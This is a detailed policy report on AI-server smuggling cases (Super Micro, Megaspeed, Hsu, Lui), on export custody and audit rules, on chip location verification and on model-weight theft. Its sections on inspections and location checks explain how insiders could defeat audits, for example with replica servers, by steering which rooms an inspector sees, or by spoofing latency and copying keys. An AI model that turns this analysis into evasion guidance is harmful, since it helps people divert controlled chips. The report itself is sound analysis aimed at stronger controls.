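In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas there to stand in for servers already shipped to China. Even an auditor who attended in person and counted carefully would have found about the right number of objects, in boxes that looked about right. The large spring diversion had happened about three months earlier, so a perfect audit could have stopped later deliveries but would not have recovered those servers.

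The Commerce Department made its own check in December 2025. According to the indictment, some of the same replicas were on display, and Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer. The officer was independent of both firms but saw only what the custodian had put in the warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas before the check.

It is uncertain whether the replicas fooled the officer. Super Micro's chief executive has said the scheme deceived federal authorities, but the Justice Department calls the display "an attempt to pass an inspection", and prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after the visit. The department's announcement does not explain what first drew investigators to Company-1, or whether they already suspected it when the officer arrived. If an inspector already suspects fraud, his visit can be useful even if he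 finds every box in place, because the people involved may lie to him.

### The three defendants

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had only the first three of these four counts. The judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

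Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge. His trial has moved from 2 November 2026 to March 2027, though some reports still give the earlier date. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, explains that Liaw's lawyer told the court in June about a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro and argued that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges.

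Sun's guilty plea to conspiracy is an admission that at least one other person took part, because conspiracy requires two or more people. The plea does not prove that the other person was Liaw, which a jury will have to decide on the evidence at Liaw's trial. Sun is due to be sentenced six months after that trial is due to start, which leaves time for him to testify if his plea deal requires it.

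### Super Micro's account of itself

Super Micro is not a defendant. When the court unsealed the indictment, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun, and Liaw resigned from the board the next day. It made its vice-president for trade compliance acting chief compliance officer, which is consistent with its view that her team had been deceived. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) wrote that the company appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes".

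Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, then led a review with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, who reported directly to them (Fortune, 2026). On 20 August 2026 the company announced that the review had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals.

Both findings could be correct even if every charge is true. Liaw was a senior manager for most of the relevant period but no longer is. The direct buyer was Company-1, so Super Micro could have sold nothing to a banned customer while large numbers of its servers went to China. Super Micro has published few details, so outsiders can't tell how far the investigators looked beyond the transactions in the indictment and what the company called "a selection" of other customers.

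Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, and a board member, Susie Giordano, led an inquiry that examined 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls, but Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was running at the time. A sample that small can easily miss a problem. If one export transaction in 20 had gone to Company-1, a random sample of 11 would have included none of them 57 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 11). Even if the sample had included one, its papers would have named a customer in Southeast Asia, and according to the indictment those papers were false.

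The 2026 review led to dismissals and other action against staff in sales, technical support and business development who had broken company policy or its code of conduct. The company has not said that any of these employees took part in the alleged scheme, but the functions it named, which do not include compliance, are the ones that deal with customers. Federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission have both subpoenaed the company.

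It is not yet clear whether Super Micro was a victim or a dishonest custodian. Prosecutors allege that the defendants lied to its compliance team, and they would not have needed false leases and replicas at a company audit if the whole firm had been involved. But one of the accused helped to run the company, and the company kept the revenue. On the public evidence so far, the compliance department looks like a victim, but the sales side does not. The company's responsibility depends on who lifted the holds and what they knew, which may come out at Liaw's trial.

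### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwanese authorities have been investigating separately. In July 2026 they detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company, Gerut reported. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* covers searches in Taiwan, Super Micro's denial that there had been a raid, and the indictment of nine people. Detention for questioning is not a charge, and the four employees may not be among the nine. The Taiwanese cases matter for understanding the role of staff because the New York indictment covers only a director, a manager and a contractor. Super Micro handed on many of the servers in Taiwan, and the people there who packed, invoiced and released them may have known a good deal or nothing.

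Singapore's prosecutors have brought fraud charges, which do not depend on American export law, over 917 servers. In February 2025 they charged three men with misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said an anonymous tip had led to the investigation. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and he did not know whether they had stayed there.

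A fraud charge suits this kind of uncertainty because it requires proof that the buyer lied to the supplier, which prosecutors can establish without tracing any servers to China. The charge also treats the supplier as the victim, whereas in the New York case prosecutors say two of the supplier's own people helped write the lies.

But Singapore may see Super Micro as more than a victim. On 13 November 2026 its Home Affairs Ministry said that it had also been investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The investigation concerns possible false declarations in server purchases and related offences. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials.

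### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing on Nvidia chips. In October 2025 the Singapore police confirmed that they were investigating it. The American government blacklisted it in November 2026, about 17 months after an on-site check in June 2025. Blacklisting is an administrative decision that requires less proof than a conviction, so it does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

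Nvidia and Megaspeed have both vouched for the chips, but both had reason to hope the chips were in place. Nvidia, which had sold them, said in October 2025 that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud business of a kind that the export rules allow. Megaspeed, which was under investigation, has its own census of its chips. Either company could still be right. An outsider could test the census by taking serial numbers from the maker's sales records and asking to see those particular chips, rather than letting Megaspeed choose which to show.

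The order of events also suggests that one visit is not enough. A check can show that chips were present that day, but not that they stayed there for the following 17 months. After the Super Micro allegations, an inspector would also want to know that the objects in the racks were working.

### When the owner is the suspect

Some of the other alleged American schemes did not require a dishonest employee. Constantin reported that around the start of October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian, Greg Lui, with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. They accuse Lui, who owned the business, of using false papers. Liaw and Chang allegedly had to deceive a compliance team, steer an auditor and pressure colleagues, whereas an owner who signs the papers himself does not have to get past anyone else in the firm.

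Alan Hao Hsu's case is further along, because he and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty to smuggling charges. Covering Katy reports that he founded the company in Texas in 2014 and that it sat inactive until October 2024, when he began buying restricted chips and running the business from a vacant office suite. Prosecutors say he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. A sales clerk ought to ask questions when a dormant company with an empty office suddenly wants that many processors, and could do so without access to secret information.

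The plea was part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also announced charges against two businessmen. Prosecutors accuse one of them, an executive, of recruiting people to inspect the goods and coaching them on what to say. These inspectors worked on behalf of the shippers and had no official role. The network also hired warehouse workers to handle the goods, and an undercover agent helped investigators follow them.

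In another case, the buyers were outsiders. The U.S. Department of Justice charged a Chinese national and two Americans over attempts to buy servers by making false statements about who would use them. An order in October 2023 failed. In April 2024 one of the three, English, tried to order another 500 servers and signed a certificate naming a company in Thailand as the end user, but that order also failed.

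The Hsu and Lui cases suggest that buyers don't need help from inside the supplier, even though the outsiders described above failed where Liaw and Chang allegedly succeeded. Hsu has admitted smuggling chips, and nobody in the public account of his case worked for the maker. If the charges against Lui are true, he moved servers worth more than half as much as the $510 million burst in spring 2025. An insider at the supplier can probably keep a scheme going longer and on a larger scale, because he hears about holds and audits before they happen, but there are too few cases, most of them untried, to confirm this.

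### Guards and independent auditors

None of the defendants in these cases is a security guard or an independent auditor. Most are people with authority over sales: a co-founder, a regional manager, a broker, and the owners or executives of trading firms. The cases do involve a "friendly" auditor, but that auditor worked for Super Micro's own compliance operation and faces no charge. The inspectors whom the Gatekeeper executive allegedly recruited were not independent either.

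Guards and storekeepers turn up repeatedly among the culprits in uranium and small arms cases but not in these, probably because the servers left each building with the consent of whoever was in charge of it. A guard at Company-1's warehouse would have seen his employer's goods going out on his employer's instructions, so there was no reason to bribe him. No independent auditors appear among the culprits either, but nothing in these accounts suggests that one ever examined Company-1's servers, so their absence is not evidence that they would be hard to corrupt.

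Prosecutors also tend to charge organisers, and a bribed dispatcher or guard may escape notice or become a witness instead. The table covers only public information, so staff may have been involved in cases marked "none named".

| Role | Accused | Deceived | Raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive of the supplier | Liaw (pleaded not guilty) | Current leaders, by Super Micro's account | None named |
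| Regional manager | Chang (at large) | None named | None named |
| Broker or contractor | Sun (pleaded guilty) | None named | None named |
| Executives of the buyer or shipper | Company-1's executives (alleged participants, not charged in the March indictment); a Gatekeeper executive (charged) | None named | None named |
| Owner of a trading firm | Hsu (pleaded guilty); Lui (charged) | None named | None named |
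| Compliance staff | None named | Super Micro's team, which also came under pressure | The same team, through its holds and audits |
| The supplier's own auditors | One allegedly "friendly" and absent (not charged) | Any who took the replicas for real servers | None named |
| Government inspector | None named | The Commerce officer, at least as the target of the attempt | Unclear |
| Warehouse and freight workers | None named | Unclear | None named |
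| Security guards | None named | Unclear | None named |
| Independent auditors | None named | None named | None named |
| Anonymous informant | Not applicable | Not applicable | The source of the tip in Singapore |

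## How chip custody and audit rules work, and where staff can defeat them

When Super Micro's compliance officers became suspicious of Company-1, American export rules required Super Micro to ask questions. The rules did not specify how to inspect a rented warehouse, whom to send, or who should choose that person. Most of the law on AI chips concerns the sale, especially what the seller knew about the buyer. It leaves handling the chips to the firms that own them.

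### What sellers and holders must do

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the "knowledge" that makes a seller liable for a diversion includes awareness that one is highly probable, so a seller who strongly suspects a diversion can't defend himself by saying he wasn't certain. BIS's red flags include orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment unsuited to the planned installation site.

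Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders or a few large distributors, which mostly supply a much larger number of small resellers. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and usually requires a foreign government to hand over the suspect.

The ordinary rules contain almost nothing about guards, warehouse workers or auditors. A company does not have to vet the people who guard a pallet of controlled servers, keep two people in the storeroom or seal the boxes. It may send its own salesman to count the stock. If chips go missing, it can disclose this to BIS in the hope of a lighter penalty, but it does not have to. The rules for uranium plants and Navy cipher offices are much stricter.

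### Diversion without moving a chip

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the supplier shipped nothing to the customer. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 94 eight-chip servers.

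The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. A data centre that starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese customer needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The chips stay in the building in such a diversion, so guards, seals and stock counts do not help. The insider risk lies with the staff who open customer accounts and check who owns each customer.

BIS expects the hardware supplier to look into this. The supplier must warn the data centre about the licence requirement and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lawyers disagree about what follows if the data centre won't provide enough information. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the exporter then knows of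 a violation. National Law Review treats the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that hands over complete but false records is in a better position than one that hands over none.

A court may strike down some or all of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency once thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

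The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Trusting these owners is reasonable, since BIS can easily reach a parent company in the United States. But the exemption does not protect against a dishonest storekeeper, because an American firm in Malaysia hires its warehouse staff from the same labour market as other firms there.

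### Stricter terms for approved data centres

In 2024 BIS opened its validated end user programme to data centres. An approved site didn't need a separate licence for each shipment, but it had to keep inventory logs, file half-yearly reports, pass a BIS security review and accept visits by American officials.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and required large approved operators to meet FedRAMP High, the federal security standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. That standard covers staff screening, entry control, equipment inventories and security incident reporting. The rule would have brought chip rules closer to those of a nuclear plant than anything before or since. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally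 rescinded most of it, including its control on model weights, in November 2026.

| Condition | Ordinary export rules | Approved data centres, 2024 | Diffusion rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and access | No set standard | BIS reviews site security before approval | Screening and entry controls under the federal standard | No set standard; checks on customers instead |
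| Inventory | Sales and shipping records | Logs and a report every six months | Equipment inventory under the federal standard | Records of customer checks; monthly supplier reports for exempt US-owned recipients |
| Missing chips | Voluntary disclosure | A shortfall should appear in the next report | Incident reporting under the federal standard | Voluntary disclosure |
| Inspection | End-use checks chosen by BIS | On-site reviews | On-site reviews | End-use checks chosen by BIS |

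Because reports are due every six months, BIS may not hear for half a year about servers that leave the day after a report. By comparison, prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went through Company-1 in about three weeks. The site's own staff also write the logs, so a thief on the loading dock is easier to catch through the reports than a manager who controls the register.

Licences to send Nvidia's H200 to China required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. The test confirms what a chip can do, but can't show where it goes afterwards.

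Since July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule works only if customs and freight staff can recognise a server, and it has no effect on chips that stay in Malaysia and are used remotely by a customer in China. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

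Power use could be quite a good check for missing servers. A site with 1,000 eight-chip servers should draw at least 10 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the meter never shows more than 5 megawatts, half the servers are idle or absent. The reading can't show which, but the electricity company has its own figures, so staff would need an accomplice there to fake them.

### Who performs each check

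Avellar and Grunewald examine several ways to find out where exported chips are. They rate the effectiveness of on-site inspection, random return requests and location verification as high, video as medium and document tracing as low. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Check | Who performs it | Whose honesty it relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's own staff | Whoever wrote the invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts | Forged papers; hidden owners; anything after the last document |
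| On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | The inspector, and the staff who escort him | Replicas; chips that arrive before the visit or leave after it |
| Video inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor, remotely | Staff who carry or maintain the cameras | Staged rooms; synthetic video; anything out of view |
| Random return request | BIS or an auditor picks the chip, the owner ships it, and a US post examines it | Keepers of the chip register; staff at the post | A diverted chip brought back in time; a convincing copy; who was using the chip |
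| Location verification | The chip maker runs the servers; exporters or users start the check | Staff who run the servers and protect the keys | Chips in transit or storage; who is using the chip |

Document tracing means comparing the parties, quantities and destinations on each document, from the licence to the warehouse receipt. Carrier tracking data is probably the most useful record, because neither the seller nor the buyer writes it. In the Super Micro case, the documents might well have matched, because Company-1 did receive the servers. Prosecutors say the false claim was that it would keep them. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is best suited to confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers.

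An on-site inspector compares serial numbers with BIS's records. The inspector should also check the identity of the people at the site, since prosecutors allege that one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. For stronger proof, the inspector can use attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

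Video audits are cheaper, but someone at the site controls what is in front of the camera. Some use fixed cameras, each in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the next. In others, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable directions make it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated footage, but they don't help if the building is full of replicas and the auditor can't test them.

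### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a central register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is weaker evidence in Singapore, because southern China is only a few hours away by air. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore also require the owner to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from another country.

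Return requests are expected to cause little disruption. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, and the requests would add "only a small fraction" to this work.

A small number of requests is enough only if many chips are missing. If a data centre has diverted half of its 2,000 chips, five random requests would include a missing chip 97 per cent of the time. If it has diverted only 5 per cent, one request a year would catch it 5 per cent of the time, and BIS would need about 59 requests to reach 95 per cent, which is more than six times the normal number of replacements. A programme with few requests can expose a data centre that is mostly a front, but it will usually miss an employee who sells a few dozen chips.

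### Counting servers when some are fake

The same kind of calculation applies to inspections, except that the inspector may fail to recognise a fake. Suppose half the servers in a warehouse are replicas and an inspector picks ten at random. If he recognises every replica he sees, he misses the fraud only when all ten are real, which has a probability of 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1 per cent.

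Now suppose he recognises a replica only 5 per cent of the time. Each server he examines then has a 2.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.05) of exposing the fraud. The chance that none of the ten exposes it is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78 per cent, so the chance of detection falls to about 22 per cent.

If f is the share of replicas, r the chance of recognising one and n the number inspected, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × r)ⁿ

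| Share of replicas | Chance of recognising one | Detection with ten inspected | Number needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 11 |
| 50% | 5% | 22% | 119 |
| 5% | 100% | 40% | 59 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | About 1,200 |

Even the figure of 119 is optimistic, because the formula is only correct if each server gives an independent chance of spotting a replica. An inspector who accepts one good copy will probably accept the next. If one inspector in 20 can tell a replica from a real server and the other 19 can't, the chance that a randomly assigned inspector detects the replicas never rises above 5 per cent, however many servers that inspector examines.

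Improving the test is much better than enlarging the sample. With attestation, a replica fails as soon as the inspector checks its identity, so five servers are enough in the first example. But attestation requires a running server, and a storage warehouse may not have the power supply to run one. The inspector would then have to open the machines or have a few of them tested elsewhere.

### When staff choose the rooms

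All these figures assume that the inspector chooses servers at random. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers spread evenly over ten rooms, and five rooms contain only replicas. If staff decide which rooms the inspector sees, they can show him the other five. He could examine all 500 servers there with a perfect test and find nothing wrong.

If an auditor chooses the rooms himself, at random, and recognises every replica, he has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fraud by inspecting one room, 78 per cent with two and 92 per cent with three. Inspecting a third room improves his chances more than checking another hundred servers in the first.

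An escort can influence which rooms are inspected even when he doesn't choose them, because he has the keys and knows the safety rules. One closed room matters little if the replicas fill five rooms, but the inspection will miss them if they are all in that room. The inspector should therefore get the floor plan beforehand, pick rooms at random after he arrives, and record any room he can't enter as unchecked. As with Megaspeed's census, he should take the serial numbers from outside records, because a storekeeper can delete chips from the site's own register.

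Staff who know the date of an audit can also defeat it by moving chips beforehand. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's text provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the practical objection is sound. Even with short notice, the date has to stay secret inside the inspector's own office. A clerk there who books the flights could be as useful to a smuggler as the escort at the site.

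### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification needs no visit. A landmark server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Half the time goes on the outward trip, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is no more than 300 km away. A chip in Hainan, the nearest part of China, would be about 2,000 km away and would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is close, but a slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested or the operator may have delayed the signal on purpose.

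Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a private high-speed line could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. The line can't carry signals faster than the physical limit, but a system that assumes slow internet routes may convert a 20-millisecond delay into a distance much shorter than 2,000 km. Placing more landmark servers near the places of concern would reduce this error.

The chip maker's staff would run the landmark servers and put the keys into the chips, so they would be insiders too. Anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. An insider could also copy a chip's key, as John Walker copied US Navy cipher keys for the Soviet Union, and have another machine in a permitted country answer in the chip's place.

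The method times a chip's responses, so it can't check a chip that is switched off. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went into unmarked boxes before anyone installed them, so there would have been no responses to time. BIS could still have noticed that the chips hadn't reported if it had kept a register of exported chips and set a deadline for each one to report.

### Nvidia's own tool

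Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia now has a product. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software combines server data with signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips. The median estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024 alone was 140,000.

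Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not said what will happen to a customer who fails one, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The seller is thus checking its own customers, and one account of Nvidia's recent history suggests that someone else should check them too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer the government later blacklisted. According to the roundup, American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Huang resigned but returned to his post 11 days later. Citing The New York Times, it also reports that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the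 case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman reportedly said the department had followed proper procedure. This account doesn't establish that anyone at Nvidia helped divert chips but, if accurate, it shows how close a seller can be to a customer it is supposed to be watching.

### Private auditors and who pays them

BIS can't make many visits itself. It had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million it had in 2025, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough.

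In a March 2026 report, Grunewald and Onni Aarne proposed that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect sites, direct video tours and review exporters' checks on their customers. An outside auditor does not take orders from the storekeeper, the sales director or the founder. But if the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, it can replace one who finds a problem.

Suppose an auditor has 20 clients of equal size, and one of them is diverting chips. If he reports it, he loses that client and 5 per cent of his income. If he conceals it and BIS finds out, he loses his accreditation and all his income. He can therefore expect to earn more by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. With two clients, that threshold rises to 50 per cent, and a bribe would raise it further. BIS would therefore have to recheck a fair number of audits itself and watch for auditors who depend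 on one big client.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement at randomly selected factories. Auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

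A warehouse is harder to recheck than a chimney because the goods may have left by the second visit. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed. Still, BIS could copy most of it by charging exporters a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Accrediting auditors without these changes would leave the firm with much the same power that Super Micro's sales side allegedly used to get a "friendly" auditor.

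### Cost, privacy and security

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement for overseas customers 17 days later. This largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate. It still seems untested on owners who don't, since nobody has published a trial against determined smugglers.

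Cost is a weak objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The higher annual figure is about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025. Inspections cost much more per site, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and cases where another check has found something odd.

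Customers have more reason to worry about privacy. A location check alone reveals little besides a chip's identity and reply time, and it does not need access to the customer's data or models. But Fleet Intelligence also collects data from the server, and a cloud company may not want its supplier to know how busy its machines are. A rule could limit what the software sends and who may see it.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should contain no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them. Supporters of location checks reply that the checks work by timing a signed message, which gives nobody the power to switch a chip off. That answers the concern about kill switches, but any added software that communicates with the outside can have faults, so independent experts should be able to test it before millions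 of chips depend on it.

### The bills before Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century, so the act was likely to become law but was not yet in force.

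The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The definition covers hardware as well as periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, and Commerce would choose. Newsroom America lists company statements as another option. The act could therefore lead to a network of landmark servers or only to a self-reporting form for the custodian. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That would close part of the gap left by voluntary disclosure.

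A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would encourage people who see the goods leave to report it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines BIS collects because of their information. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass the person who made the report. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill is not among the three chip measures Eastland lists in the defence package, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

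Civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a $510 million diversion could bring a fine of just over $1 billion and a reward of $100 million to $300 million for the employee who reported it. A smuggler could not easily outbid that to keep a warehouse worker silent. But the reward comes only from fines that BIS collects. An employee who reports a rich server maker might receive enough to retire, while one who reports a shell company with no assets might get nothing.

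## Model weights, 2023 to 2026: custody of something that can be copied

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A stock count can't reveal that somebody has copied the weights, just as it couldn't reveal that John Walker had photographed key lists. A company can keep a register of its authorised copies and a log of who opens them. Beyond that, custody means controlling who can read the weights, who can copy them and how much data can leave the building.

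Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions, and the developer can't take the copy back.

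### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of documents about its computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. By early 2023, Ding was founding his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

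Sources differ on how much he took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, and a later indictment cited more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 held trade secrets. The figure of 105 is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's figure, unless it counts documents rather than pages.

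Google found Ding's uploads only in late December 2023, 19 months after the first one, after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The 2024 indictment says that he changed the form of the files before uploading them, which helped him evade immediate detection. His network history had recorded the uploads, but nobody examined it until Google had another reason to suspect him.

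Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though Ding was at the office. An entry log shows which badge was used but not who used it, so someone has to compare the badge with the person's face.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and kept the others, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had that intent or knowledge when he copied the files. Ding did not apply to a Chinese state talent programme until late 2023, months after the copying described at trial.

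On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low, and that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

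Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents. The jury did not accept this as an excuse, but the argument raises a serious concern about Google's custody of the files. When thousands of people can open a file, any of them could leak it, and the access log is too long for anyone to read.

### Has anyone stolen the weights themselves?

Later accusations have also concerned files other than weights. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, claiming that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. These are civil claims, and no criminal conviction supports them. Even if xAI proved them, the files would have gone to an American competitor, so xAI would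 have lost custody of them but they would not have been diverted abroad.

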